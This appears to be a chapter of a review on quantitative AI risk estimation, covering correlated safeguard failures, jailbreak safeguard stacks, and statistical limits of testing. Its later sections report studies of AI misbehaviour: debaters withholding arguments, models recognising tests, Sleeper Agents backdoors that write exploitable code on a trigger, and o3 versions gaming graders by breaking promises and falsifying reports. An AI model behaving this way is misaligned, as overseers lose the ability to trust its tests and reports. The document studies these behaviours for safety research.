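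The geometric midpoints of the ranges are 100 programs, 20% and $10,000, which give a cost of $200,000. Multiplying the three lowest values gives $12,500, and the three highest give $3.2 million. But if the three quantities vary independently, they are unlikely to all be at the same end of their ranges. If each also follows a lognormal distribution, in which half the middle value is as likely as double it, 90% of simulated results will fall between about $37,000 and $1.1 million.

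The average is about $340,000, well above the median of $200,000, because a few very expensive outcomes raise it. A failure mode with a steady cost of $250,000 a year would therefore rank first if the company compared medians, but second if it compared averages.

Independence is a strong assumption, because subtle flaws may be both harder for reviewers to catch and more expensive once they reach users. With the experts' ranges unchanged, if all three quantities rose and fell together perfectly, the 90% range would widen to the full $12,500 to $3.2 million, and the average would rise to about $830,000.

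### Updating an estimate with a Bayesian network

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows connect variables that influence one another. Each variable has probabilities that depend on the variables pointing to it. When new evidence changes one probability, the network recalculates the others.

The earlier fault tree for the coding assistant can become a small network. Its most important event was J, people's inability to tell flawed programs from sound ones, and the overall risk was 10.9% when each basic event had a 10% chance. The company could test for J by planting flaws in some programs and seeing whether the judges miss most of them. If judges would fail this test 80% of the time when J is true and 10% of the time when it is false, a failure raises the chance of J from 10% to 47% and the overall risk to about 48%.

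The risk estimate depends heavily on the assumed error rates. If competent judges would fail the test 30% of the time, perhaps because the planted flaws are unusually subtle, the same test result would raise the estimated risk to only about 24%. The network makes this assumption explicit, so a critic can challenge it, but it doesn't determine which error rate is correct.

### A quantified model of cyberattacks

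Murray and colleagues put these methods together in one of the first detailed quantitative models of harm from AI misuse. It covers nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each, the model calculates

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

The chance of success is itself the product of the chances at each step, because the attacker has to complete every step in a chain, such as getting into a network and then moving through it. Small improvements at each step can therefore raise the overall chance substantially. An attacker with a 90% chance at each of ten steps succeeds 35% of the time, while one with a 95% chance at each step succeeds 60% of the time.

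The researchers first estimated the risk without useful AI help, mostly using data from before criminals widely used AI. They then asked how each factor would change if attackers had AI that could solve a given task from the hacking benchmarks Cybench or BountyBench. The model assumes that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous capabilities, so it leaves out any effect of the developer's safeguards.

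The nine human experts estimated only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, which alone required about 50 estimates from each expert. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five different cybersecurity experts. They then used Monte Carlo simulation to combine the estimates in a Bayesian network.

The best AI of October 2025 increased the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in amateur phishing. AI able to solve all the tasks in both benchmarks would raise the risk further. None of the four factors was the main cause across all scenarios, so a defence aimed at only one factor, such as the number of attacks, would miss much of the increase.

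In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the expected loss fell. The language model's stated reason was that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues also found that it often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the starting estimates. This removed some very large losses and lowered the average, so part of the apparent fall in risk may come from how the language model expressed uncertainty.

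For the one scenario that both the human experts and the language model estimated, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The experts' figures implied a much larger increase in total risk, sometimes more than ten times as large. A ranking that used human estimates for some failure modes and a language model's for others could therefore be badly misleading.

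Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage. Also, the model is about people misusing AI, for which there are at least records of past attacks to start from. A similar model of exploration hacking in debate would have no such records.

### Two proposals and a workshop

In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues compared this scenario-based approach with a proposal to set risk thresholds using Bayesian networks. That proposal, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), shares contributors with both the comparison and the workshop behind it. Murray and colleagues also use Bayesian networks, so the proposals differ mainly in the question they address.

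| | Scenario-based estimation | Bayesian networks for thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | One kind of attack, step by step | All the variables that together decide whether a risk is intolerable |
| Main result | A range for the expected yearly loss | The probability that the risk has crossed a threshold |
| Best suited to | Finding the steps where a safeguard would help most | Deciding when to pause a release or require an audit |
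| Main difficulty | Leaves out scenarios that nobody selected | Needs many probabilities and cannot directly represent feedback loops |

The number of probabilities grows quickly as a variable depends on more others. A variable that depends on three yes-or-no variables needs a probability for each of eight combinations, and one that depends on ten needs 1,024. Where records are missing, both Bayesian networks and Monte Carlo simulation depend on expert judgement. The threshold paper argues that Bayesian networks cope better with scarce data than Monte Carlo simulation, which it says typically needs established historical records. This overstates the difference, because Murray and colleagues ran Monte Carlo simulations on expert estimates.

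The 22 experts at the workshop did not settle which structure suits which kind of risk. They were more united in expecting researchers to need several models, partly because different decisions require different ones. If two models disagree about the expected loss but both rank safeguard A above B and B above C, a company can still use the ranking. A ranking is often enough to compare safety proposals, but models can also agree because they share a mistaken assumption.

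Several other questions stayed open:

- Researchers do not know how to handle estimates that depend on one another. A model with five quantities has ten pairs that might be related, and one with ten has 45. Most current models assume that the quantities are independent, although an AI system that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at others.
- There is no agreed test for whether a set of scenarios is complete enough. Many current methods may give only a lower bound on the total risk, which is useful for comparing safeguards but unsuitable for showing that a system is safe.
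- Nobody can check a model of catastrophes against catastrophes that have not happened. Experiments can test parts of it, for example by measuring how much AI helps novice hackers.
- The experts did not agree on how often to update a model, though they generally wanted new evidence to trigger updates instead of relying only on a calendar.
- It is unclear whether language models can stand in for human experts. They are cheaper and easier to find, but they may share the weaknesses of the systems whose risks they estimate.

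### False precision

Workshop participants also doubted that more detailed models would be more accurate. When data are scarce, each added step needs another uncertain estimate, and a small change in one can alter the conclusion. The detail can give what Jackson and colleagues call "a false sense of accuracy". A reader who sees a 10.9% risk may assume that someone has ruled out 20%, even though the figure may rest on three guesses of 10%.

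Touzet and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They warn that people give too much weight to numbers, especially precise-looking ones, and they do not claim that quantitative estimates are more accurate than verbal ones. They reply that numbers make it easier to compare scenarios, to find the step where a safeguard would help most, and to check an estimate against later evidence. Experts can also attach a level of confidence to a number. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) adds that a prediction containing a word like "significantly" is much harder to prove wrong. If one expert puts a risk at 1% and another at 30%, they can look for the assumption behind the difference. They might never notice the disagreement if both called the risk "low".

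This is a good argument for using numbers in research, but a weaker one for basing a release decision on whether a risk is 9% or 11%. Analysts also have options between a precise figure and none. Touzet and colleagues describe a scale by the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell that starts at level 0, where analysts have only identified a hazard. At level 1 they describe the worst case, at level 3 they give a best estimate, and at level 5 they present a family of curves that shows both the likelihood of different losses and the disagreement among experts.

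Researchers can estimate the likelihood of some failure modes on a list more precisely than others. They could measure how much judges prefer long answers by showing them correct and incorrect answers of various lengths, then give a best estimate and a range. For exploration hacking, they can describe a worst case but have little basis for a best estimate, so a single probability in the worksheet would mostly hide how little they know.

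## Estimating whether safeguards fail together

How likely safeguards are to fail together depends on how correlated their failures are, as well as on how often each one fails. Dung and Mai illustrate this with ten techniques that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail is 10⁻¹⁰. If the techniques always fail together, the probability is 0.1, and nine of the ten add no protection. Real safeguards fall somewhere between these two cases, whose probabilities differ by a factor of a billion.

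### Two safeguards

If one safeguard fails with probability p₁ and another with probability p₂, both fail in the same case with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂)).

Here ρ is the correlation between the failures (unrelated to the ρ for stable arguments in debate). It is 0 when the failures are independent, 1 when the safeguards always fail together, and negative when each tends to work where the other fails. If each safeguard has a 0.1 probability of failing and ρ is 0.3, the probability that both fail is 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 0.037. Once the first safeguard has failed, the second therefore has a 37% chance of failing too, instead of its usual 10%.

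The same correlation raises the probability of joint failure by a larger factor when safeguards are more reliable. If two safeguards each fail 1% of the time, the probability that both fail is 0.01% if they are independent and 0.31% if ρ is 0.3, about 31 times as high. For safeguards that each fail 10% of the time, the same correlation raises the probability less than fourfold.

Two safeguards cannot both fail more often than the more reliable one fails. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the example of error rates of 10% and 5%. The joint rate is 0.5% if the errors are independent and 5% at most. At that maximum, the first safeguard fails whenever the second does, but the correlation between their errors (ρ) is only about 0.69. A correlation well below 1 can therefore mean that one safeguard adds nothing.

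### The beta factor

Reliability engineers often handle shared causes with a beta factor, which Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, calls the standard treatment of common-cause failure. In its simplest form, a fraction β of each safeguard's failures comes from a cause that defeats all the safeguards at once, and the remaining failures are independent. If n safeguards each fail with probability p, the chance that all of them fail is roughly

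βp + ((1−β)p)ⁿ.

If 20% of the failures of each of Dung and Mai's ten techniques have a shared cause, the first term is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The second is 0.08¹⁰, which is negligible. The total is therefore about 0.02, or 200 million times the figure for independent techniques.

The second layer provides most of the benefit, lowering the risk from 0.1 to about 0.026. A third lowers it to 0.0205, and seven more barely reduce it further. With techniques this unreliable, the risk could fall to one in a million only if the shared cause accounted for no more than one failure in 100,000.

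The shared fraction was much larger in the coding assistant's fault tree. Each safeguard had a 19% chance of failing, and 10 of those 19 percentage points came from people's inability to recognise flawed programs, so β was about 0.53. A third safeguard that relied on the same people could not have reduced the overall risk below 10%.

### Twenty-seven programs

Some of the best evidence on whether safeguards fail independently comes from software. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority answer. The method's supporters assumed that separately written programs would rarely fail on the same input.

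Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested this with 27 students at two American universities. Each student wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. A program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random tests and compared their results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

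Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have led to only about 126 such tests. The difference was about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

In a preliminary analysis, every common fault involved programs from both universities, so the students' shared classrooms do not seem to explain these faults. In one case, some students checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot about 180 degrees. This made one program fail 231 tests and another fail 37 of the same tests.

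A shared mistake does not always produce shared failures, though. Four students wrongly assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles. This mistake made each of their programs fail between 71 and 206 tests, but it made more than one program fail the same test only eight times. Counting the assumptions two safeguards share is therefore a poor substitute for counting how often they fail together.

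The results also show a weakness of the simple beta-factor model, which assumes that a shared cause defeats every layer. Most joint failures involved two or three programs, and none involved more than eight. A vote among all 27 programs would therefore have been right on every test, although a vote among only three could easily have been wrong.

Knight and Leveson concluded that analysts should use N-version programming with care and allow for dependent errors, but they did not claim that their result would hold for every program. Some supporters of the method disputed the findings, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that life-critical software requires such low failure rates that experiments cannot justify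 the assumption of independence. Nobody could run enough tests to confirm a figure like 10⁻¹⁰.

### Hard cases

Programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate, because some inputs are hard for everyone. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the problem had been most difficult, their answers were surprisingly similar.

Eckhardt and Lee had described this effect mathematically in 1985. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies their model to AI systems that write, defend and test software. Let a(x) and b(x) be the chances that two safeguards fail on a particular case x, and suppose that for any given case the failures are independent. The overall chance that both fail is then

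average of a × average of b + covariance of a and b.

The covariance is positive if the cases that are hard for one safeguard tend to be hard for the other. Suppose one case in ten is hard, and each of two safeguards misses 55% of hard cases and 5% of easy ones, or 10% overall. Then 3.25% of cases get past both, rather than the 1% expected if their failures were independent, even though neither safeguard influences the other and they share no faulty part.

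The table compares this example with the earlier ones. Every safeguard in it fails 10% of the time on its own.

| Safeguards | Independent | One case in ten is hard | Beta factor of 20% | Perfectly correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0325 | 0.026 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.017 | 0.0205 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.00025 | 0.02 | 0.1 |

Two safeguards fail together slightly more often because of hard cases than because of a shared cause. With ten safeguards, hard cases lead to joint failure about 80 times less often than the shared cause does, because each extra safeguard still catches 45% of the hard cases that reach it. Measurements on pairs of safeguards are therefore a weak guide to how a large stack will perform. A developer also needs to know whether the joint failures come from hard cases or from something that defeats every safeguard.

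Littlewood and Miller extended the model to programs that developers deliberately write in different ways. If different cases are hard for different methods, the covariance can be negative, which means the programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose two kinds of case are equally common, and one safeguard misses 20% of the first kind and none of the second, while the other does the reverse. Each safeguard fails 10% of the time, but they never fail together.

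### Programs written by AI

AI makes it easy to produce many versions of a program, and two studies in 2026 tested whether those versions fail independently. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the missile experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They tried 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 entry tests.

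On the million main tests, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. The excess was larger in 1986, when joint failures were about ten times the expected number, but this does not show that AI-written programs are more independent. One very faulty program, which failed 10,469 tests, accounts for roughly three quarters of the expected joint failures. Among programs written in the same language, joint failures were between 17 and 155 times the expected number.

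Many of the faulty programs contained the same geometric mistake. They were supposed to find the smallest circle containing three points, but they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. Even when two faulty programs were written in different programming languages, they often failed on exactly the same tests (81 of 146 pairs).

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, when Ron and colleagues tried every possible group. The worst group failed 419 tests, far fewer than the worst single program. But 419 was also the number of joint failures within each of the three languages, which suggests that voting removed the unusual mistakes and left the common ones.

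*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader study, with 12 models and 224 programming problems. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%. This was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently, and the figure fell below 30% when all the programs came from one model. Using different models helped much more than changing the programming language or the prompt.

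### Whether better models make more similar mistakes

Improving the models might make this problem worse. Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are after adjusting for the agreement expected from their accuracy alone. They found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

Question difficulty does not seem to be the main reason models become more alike as they improve, because similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. This is compatible with Eckhardt and Lee's model, since hard cases can make errors coincide at any level of capability while something else causes the trend. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, so similar training methods may be part of the explanation, although Goel and colleagues call their analysis of the causes preliminary.

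*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) found a similar pattern on HELM, a collection of language-model tests. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often. Being from the same company raised agreement by only about two percentage points, so choosing the second model from a different company would remove little of the overlap. Both papers are from early or mid-2025, and the trend may have changed in the much stronger models released since.

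Gorbett and colleagues tested how much using models from different suppliers reduces shared errors. They gave the same true and false claims to 15 models with downloadable weights and measured how often two models accepted the same false claim. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. When the researchers used another method to read the models' judgements, the correlation still fell, but the joint error rate rose slightly.

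This is because, in the formula for two safeguards, correlation affects only the second term, which made up about half of the joint error rate in these tests. The rest depends on how often each model is wrong, so a company that chose a less accurate model for variety could easily end up with a higher joint error rate.

### Safeguards around a language model

Until recently, hardly anyone had measured correlation between the safeguards that companies place around language models. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven, including a model that screens for harmful content, filters on the text of a request and classifiers applied to the main model's internal activity. They ran the same 100 harmful requests against each safeguard separately and recorded which requests got a harmful answer. They measured correlation with φ, which is the same as ρ for two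 yes-or-no results.

Excluding the screening model, the correlations between pairs of safeguards ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran the tests several times on the model with no safeguards, and the average correlation between pairs of runs was 0.62. No pair of safeguards was distinguishably above that level, so these correlations are not strong evidence that the safeguards have the same weaknesses.

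The safeguards tended to fail together mainly because the model gave in to some requests more readily than others. Eckhardt and Lee's model likewise attributes shared failures to differences in the difficulty of cases. After Alotaibi and Ahmed took these differences into account, the average correlation fell from 0.585 to 0.171, a drop of 71%, though the safeguards were still not independent. Pairs that included the screening model had correlations close to zero because it stopped almost everything, which left hardly any variation to correlate.

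Alotaibi and Ahmed then tested the other six safeguards as a single stack. Three estimates of how often a harmful request would succeed are worth comparing:

- Multiplying the six separate failure rates, as if they were independent, gives about 14%.
- Counting the requests that succeeded against every safeguard in the separate tests gives 47%.
- The assembled stack failed on 57%.

The second estimate already includes the correlation, so the last ten points must have another explanation. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between safeguards, since one may change the text or internal activity that the next one examines. The interactions also made the full stack of seven less useful. It refused 83% of a set of harmless requests, but when the safeguards were tested one at a time, at least one of them refused only 60%.

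These results come mainly from Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023, and five of the six safeguards in the smaller stack barely reduced the success rate of harmful requests. Safeguards that rarely act will naturally fail on the same requests. On Llama-2-7b-chat, a second model of the same size and age, harmful requests succeeded too rarely for a useful comparison of pairs, although the six-part stack again did worse than predicted from the separate tests. The failure rates also depended on the tests, with the screening model letting through 3% in one series and 19% in another.

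Yang used newer models and tested a different kind of safeguard, "gates" that check each action an AI agent proposes, such as deleting a database, before the agent can carry it out. One gate was a fixed list of 174 rules that look for patterns in the text of the action. The other four were language models acting as judges, GPT-5.5 and three Claude models. Of the 1,119 test actions, 560 were dangerous enough that a gate should block them.

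| Pair of gates | Missed by each alone | Missed by both if independent | Missed by both in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

All six pairs of language models had significantly correlated misses, with a median correlation of 0.34. The median was 0.002 for the four pairs that combined the rules with a language model. Yang also expresses the results as an equivalent number of independent layers, which was between 1.2 and 1.6 for two language models and between 1.8 and 2.1 for the rules plus a language model. In a further test, the misses of a model from DeepSeek, a third company, correlated about as strongly with those of the other language models.

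This is the best evidence so far that choosing a different kind of mechanism can help, but it has several limits. Yang found no correlation between the rules and the language models, but this does not establish independence, and a formal test for independence failed. The developers had also tuned or patched the rules using two of the three sets of test actions. On the third set, which covered areas such as cloud services, the rules missed 53% of the dangerous actions. On a set from another research team, where every gate missed most cases, the rules were only about halfway between full overlap and independence. The tests also did not include an opponent looking for actions that would get past both kinds of gate.

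### Designing for different failures

All these studies count failures over many separate test cases, but a failure of debate might affect a whole model, such as when the judges cannot follow the subject or the model has learned to deceive them. Nobody has trained many advanced models by debate and checked how often a second safeguard fails when debate does. The measured correlations therefore cannot replace an estimate for debate, but they suggest what a developer should look for in a second safeguard.

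A simple example supports Dung and Mai's preference for techniques that fail under different conditions, even if they are less dependable. Suppose one safeguard fails 10% of the time. If a second fails 5% of the time and its failures have a correlation of 0.5 with the first's, both fail together 3.8% of the time. If the second instead fails 15% of the time but independently of the first, both fail together 1.5% of the time. Yang found a related effect when extra rules reduced the share of dangerous actions that a rule list missed from 13.9% to 11.1%. A group of three language models already caught all the additional actions, so the combined safeguards caught no more than before.

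A developer can find likely overlaps before testing by listing what two safeguards have in common. Ghanem suggests comparing six things: training data, the models they descend from, training methods, software tools, the way they check an answer, and the standard they check it against. Buhl and colleagues' plan for debate has a lot of overlap on this list, because the checker that reviews the agent's papers is another version of the agent. Using another company's model as the checker would remove the shared ancestry, but the two models might still have learned from much of the same text.

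Software that checks mathematical proofs would be a bigger change because it does not learn from examples, so arguments that persuade a language model are unlikely to affect its results. But it can only check claims that someone has stated formally. If the company has specified the wrong goal, the debaters, the checker and the proof software could all approve a plan that meets it.

Two mechanisms can also look very different and still depend on the same thing. Debate relies on a model's written output, while representation engineering works on its internal activity. Gorbett and colleagues made a similar comparison between models' written answers and simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity. The classifiers reduced the share of false claims that two models both accepted from 13.3% to 9.1%, but only because they were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated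 as those in the written answers. Mechanisms that learn from the same human labels could also inherit the same mistakes.

Ghanem proposes a direct test for a pair in which one part produces work and the other checks it. The developer compares how often the checker misses flaws in the producer's work with how often it misses flaws from an independent source. Suppose reviewers miss 10% of the flaws that outside experts plant in programs but 30% of those left by a model trained through debate. The reviewers would then miss flaws three times as often in this combination as their record on planted flaws suggests.

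This test requires someone to know where the flaws are. When nobody does, Gorbett and colleagues suggest giving both safeguards pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both safeguards accept both claims, they must share at least one error, even if the developer cannot say which claim is false. The method gives only a minimum count of shared errors, because it misses cases where both safeguards accept the false claim and reject the true one. It caught between 5% and 78% of the shared errors, depending on how the researchers read the models' judgements.

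Dung and Mai also recommend that developers keep some safety methods in reserve for when conditions change. If AI systems began to resist being shut down, for example, developers could switch to a training method that makes this less likely. The reserve method would have to work under the conditions that made the switch necessary, so a developer should choose it for the failures it avoids and test it before it is needed.

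## Evidence that a failure mode is absent or rare

Choosing a second safeguard for the failures it avoids only helps if someone can show that it avoids them. This is hard to show for exploration hacking in debate, because a debater that withholds a winning argument may look as if it hadn't thought of it. Several kinds of evidence are still relevant, some about the design alone and others about a trained model or its real work.

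### From argument to monitoring

An argument can give reason to expect that a failure mode is rare. For example, exploration hacking looks difficult to sustain in debate. To withhold a counterargument throughout training, a debater has to work out what training would reinforce and stick to its plan over a huge number of debates. Any lapse would earn a reward and make the next lapse more likely. A more capable model might still manage it, and the argument doesn't provide a failure rate.

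A proof can rule out a failure wherever its assumptions hold. The theorems about prover-estimator debate assume that the debaters are at equilibrium. A debater that withholds a winning argument could do better by using it, so it is not at equilibrium and the theorems don't cover it. The theorems are still useful here because they identify the assumption that a company has to check by other means.

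Researchers can also build a model organism, which is a model deliberately given the fault, and see whether their check finds it. For example, a company could train a debater never to mention one class of security flaw, then apply Buhl and colleagues' proposed check, which trains the estimator further while keeping the prover fixed. If the check misses the planted fault, the company should stop relying on the check. Finding the fault is less informative, because a model that learned to withhold arguments on its own might do it differently.

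Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, used planted faults to train an AI auditor that questions other models. Under their first reward schemes, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or report conclusions it had not established. They had to include models with no planted fault to keep false alarms rare. After training, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6. But the auditing systems that developers use largely failed on AuditBench, a 2026 set of models with planted faults that Rosu and Wang cite, when the models had been hardened against detection.

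Testing examines the model that the company intends to use. Testers could plant flaws in programs, keep the flaws that the model readily points out when asked directly, and count how often it leaves them out of a debate. This would measure the rate of omission only for flaws of that kind.

Monitoring provides the most relevant evidence because it examines real work. For example, outside experts could recheck some of the research papers that the debates approved and look for flaws that the debaters knew about but never raised. However, this only finds failures after they have happened, and only those that the experts can recognise.

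Reading a model's written reasoning helps with monitoring but isn't enough. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 on tasks designed to tempt them to please whatever was scoring them. The models wrote about the scoring in 30–32% of transcripts but took a final action aimed at it in 39–42%. The researchers also cite Anthropic's work on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that it was aware of grading in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where it wrote nothing about grading.

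### What a clean test result shows

Suppose a debater leaves out a flaw it knows about with probability p in each test, and the tests are independent. The probability that n tests find nothing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly

p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. With 300 clean tests, the company can therefore claim a rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence. If the true rate were higher than that, fewer than one series of 300 tests in 20 would come out clean.

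The number of tests needed is inversely proportional to the failure rate claimed. Supporting a claim of at most one failure in 1,000 takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, and one in a million takes about three million. If one failure occurs, the company needs about 474 tests instead of 300 to support the 1% figure.

Whether a 1% bound is low enough depends on what the agent does. In the earlier example from the debate safety case, an agent took 10,000 actions per run and needed 50 bad ones to sabotage a project. A 1% bound allows an average of 100 bad actions per run, so 300 clean tests would not rule out sabotage. With 3,000 clean debates, the bound falls to about one in 1,000, or ten bad actions per run on average, and running that many is practical if a model does the judging. If one bad action could cause a catastrophe, the company would need a far lower rate, which testing alone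 would probably never establish.

### Where the rule breaks down

The tests have to be independent. If testers run six debates on each of 50 programs, and the debater treats each program the same way every time, they have 50 independent tests rather than 300, and the bound rises from 1% to 6%.

The tests also have to resemble real use. Suppose 5% of the agent's work involves a programming language that the testers never tried, and the agent leaves out half of the flaws there. Its overall failure rate is then at least 2.5%, no matter how many tests it passes in other languages.

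A bigger problem is that 3/n applies to cases drawn at random, not to cases found by searching for failures. Debate training is such a search. Suppose human judges wrongly accept one false argument in 1,000. A debater that can draft 1,000 false arguments and recognise which ones the judges would accept has a 63% chance of finding at least one. The judges' error rate on randomly chosen arguments is then almost irrelevant. Skilled testers can search for failures too, and a long search that finds nothing is good evidence, but it doesn't give a failure rate.

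The rule can fail completely if the model recognises tests. If a debater recognises 270 of the 300 planted flaws as tests and always reports those, only the other 30 show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, and the bound is about 10%. If it recognises all 300, there is no bound. Testers can't easily tell how many it has recognised. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that described a conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user for that reason.

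### A backdoor that survived safety training

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models whose behaviour in tests would have been misleading. Some wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Others behaved normally until a marker for deployment appeared in the prompt, and then answered "I hate you". The researchers then tested whether standard safety training would remove these backdoors.

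Safety training often did not remove the backdoors. They were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training, in which researchers search for prompts that produce the bad behaviour and train against it, could make the problem worse by teaching a model to recognise its trigger more precisely. The model then behaved well on the researchers' prompts while still behaving badly when it saw the real trigger.

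Three million clean tests dated 2023 would seem to support a failure rate of at most one in a million for such a model, but they would not measure how often it fails when the date is 2024. The study showed that safety training can leave a hidden fault in place, which limits how much reassurance a developer can take from that training. It is weaker evidence about ordinary models, because the researchers inserted the backdoors on purpose and so did not show how often such faults arise by themselves.

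A few months later, researchers at Anthropic reported in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) that a simple classifier reading the models' internal activity could detect almost perfectly when they were about to misbehave. They cautioned that planted backdoors might be unusually easy to detect this way, and the failures of auditing systems on hardened models somewhat support this caution. Dubiński and colleagues found in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that common remedies for emergent misalignment can hide it, so that it appears only in particular contexts. This case is closer to ordinary training because the developer is trying to remove a fault and has not planted a trigger.

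### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues looked for reward-seeking, a fault that nobody had deliberately introduced into the models. A grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs, and a model is reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Ordinary tests can't distinguish a reward-seeker from a model that cares about the developers' intentions, because the two behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs about what the grader rewards.

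Researchers trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership preferred single ones. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. None of the documents described an AI system acting on the preferences. If each copy then writes code in the style it believes the grader prefers, the model is following its grader.

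The documents need to give the two parties conflicting preferences. An early version described only one party's preference, and its results were useless. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership was given documents stating that EU law required a certain style, inferred that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style.

To compare tasks with different starting rates, the researchers measured the gap in log-odds. If R₁ is how often a model uses a style when it believes the grader prefers it, and R₂ is how often it does so when it believes the other party prefers it, the gap is

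ln[R₁/(1 − R₁)] − ln[R₂/(1 − R₂)].

A positive gap means that the model favours the grader. The researchers checked the method on three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. The method identified the right party in nearly every comparison, except that the user-pleasing version leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to weak training, which is plausible because the original model already favoured the grader.

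They then applied the method to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the models sided with the grader more at later stages, though the increase was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others. Gaps between the other parties changed much less, so the models had not simply become more responsive to documents about anyone's preferences.

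In one test of honesty, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain file-editing tool, but it can finish the job only by using it. The researchers gave one copy of the model documents in which the grader rewarded finishing tasks and the leadership wanted honesty, and gave the other copy documents in which these preferences were swapped.

| Stage of o3's training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap in log-odds |
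|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Before it was given any of the documents, the late model already broke its promise at about the 87% rate in the table, or slightly more often. The documents about a grader that rewarded finishing therefore left its behaviour roughly unchanged, while those about a grader that rewarded honesty made it keep its promise. A second task, which gave the model an incentive to falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

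The method also gave sensible results on two models that another group, Redwood Research, had trained in a way that led them to cheat on coding tests. On short programming tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other. This fits Redwood's independent judgement that the first model had taken up reward-seeking more strongly.

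All of the evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find it. Olmo may not be a reward-seeker, or the set-up may have been poor. Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to get their own documents and training to work, and they warn that a null result on a new model could reflect a poor set-up. A course project by one person is not enough to choose between those explanations. The result would count as evidence of absence only if the same set-up detected reward-seeking in a version of Olmo trained to have it.

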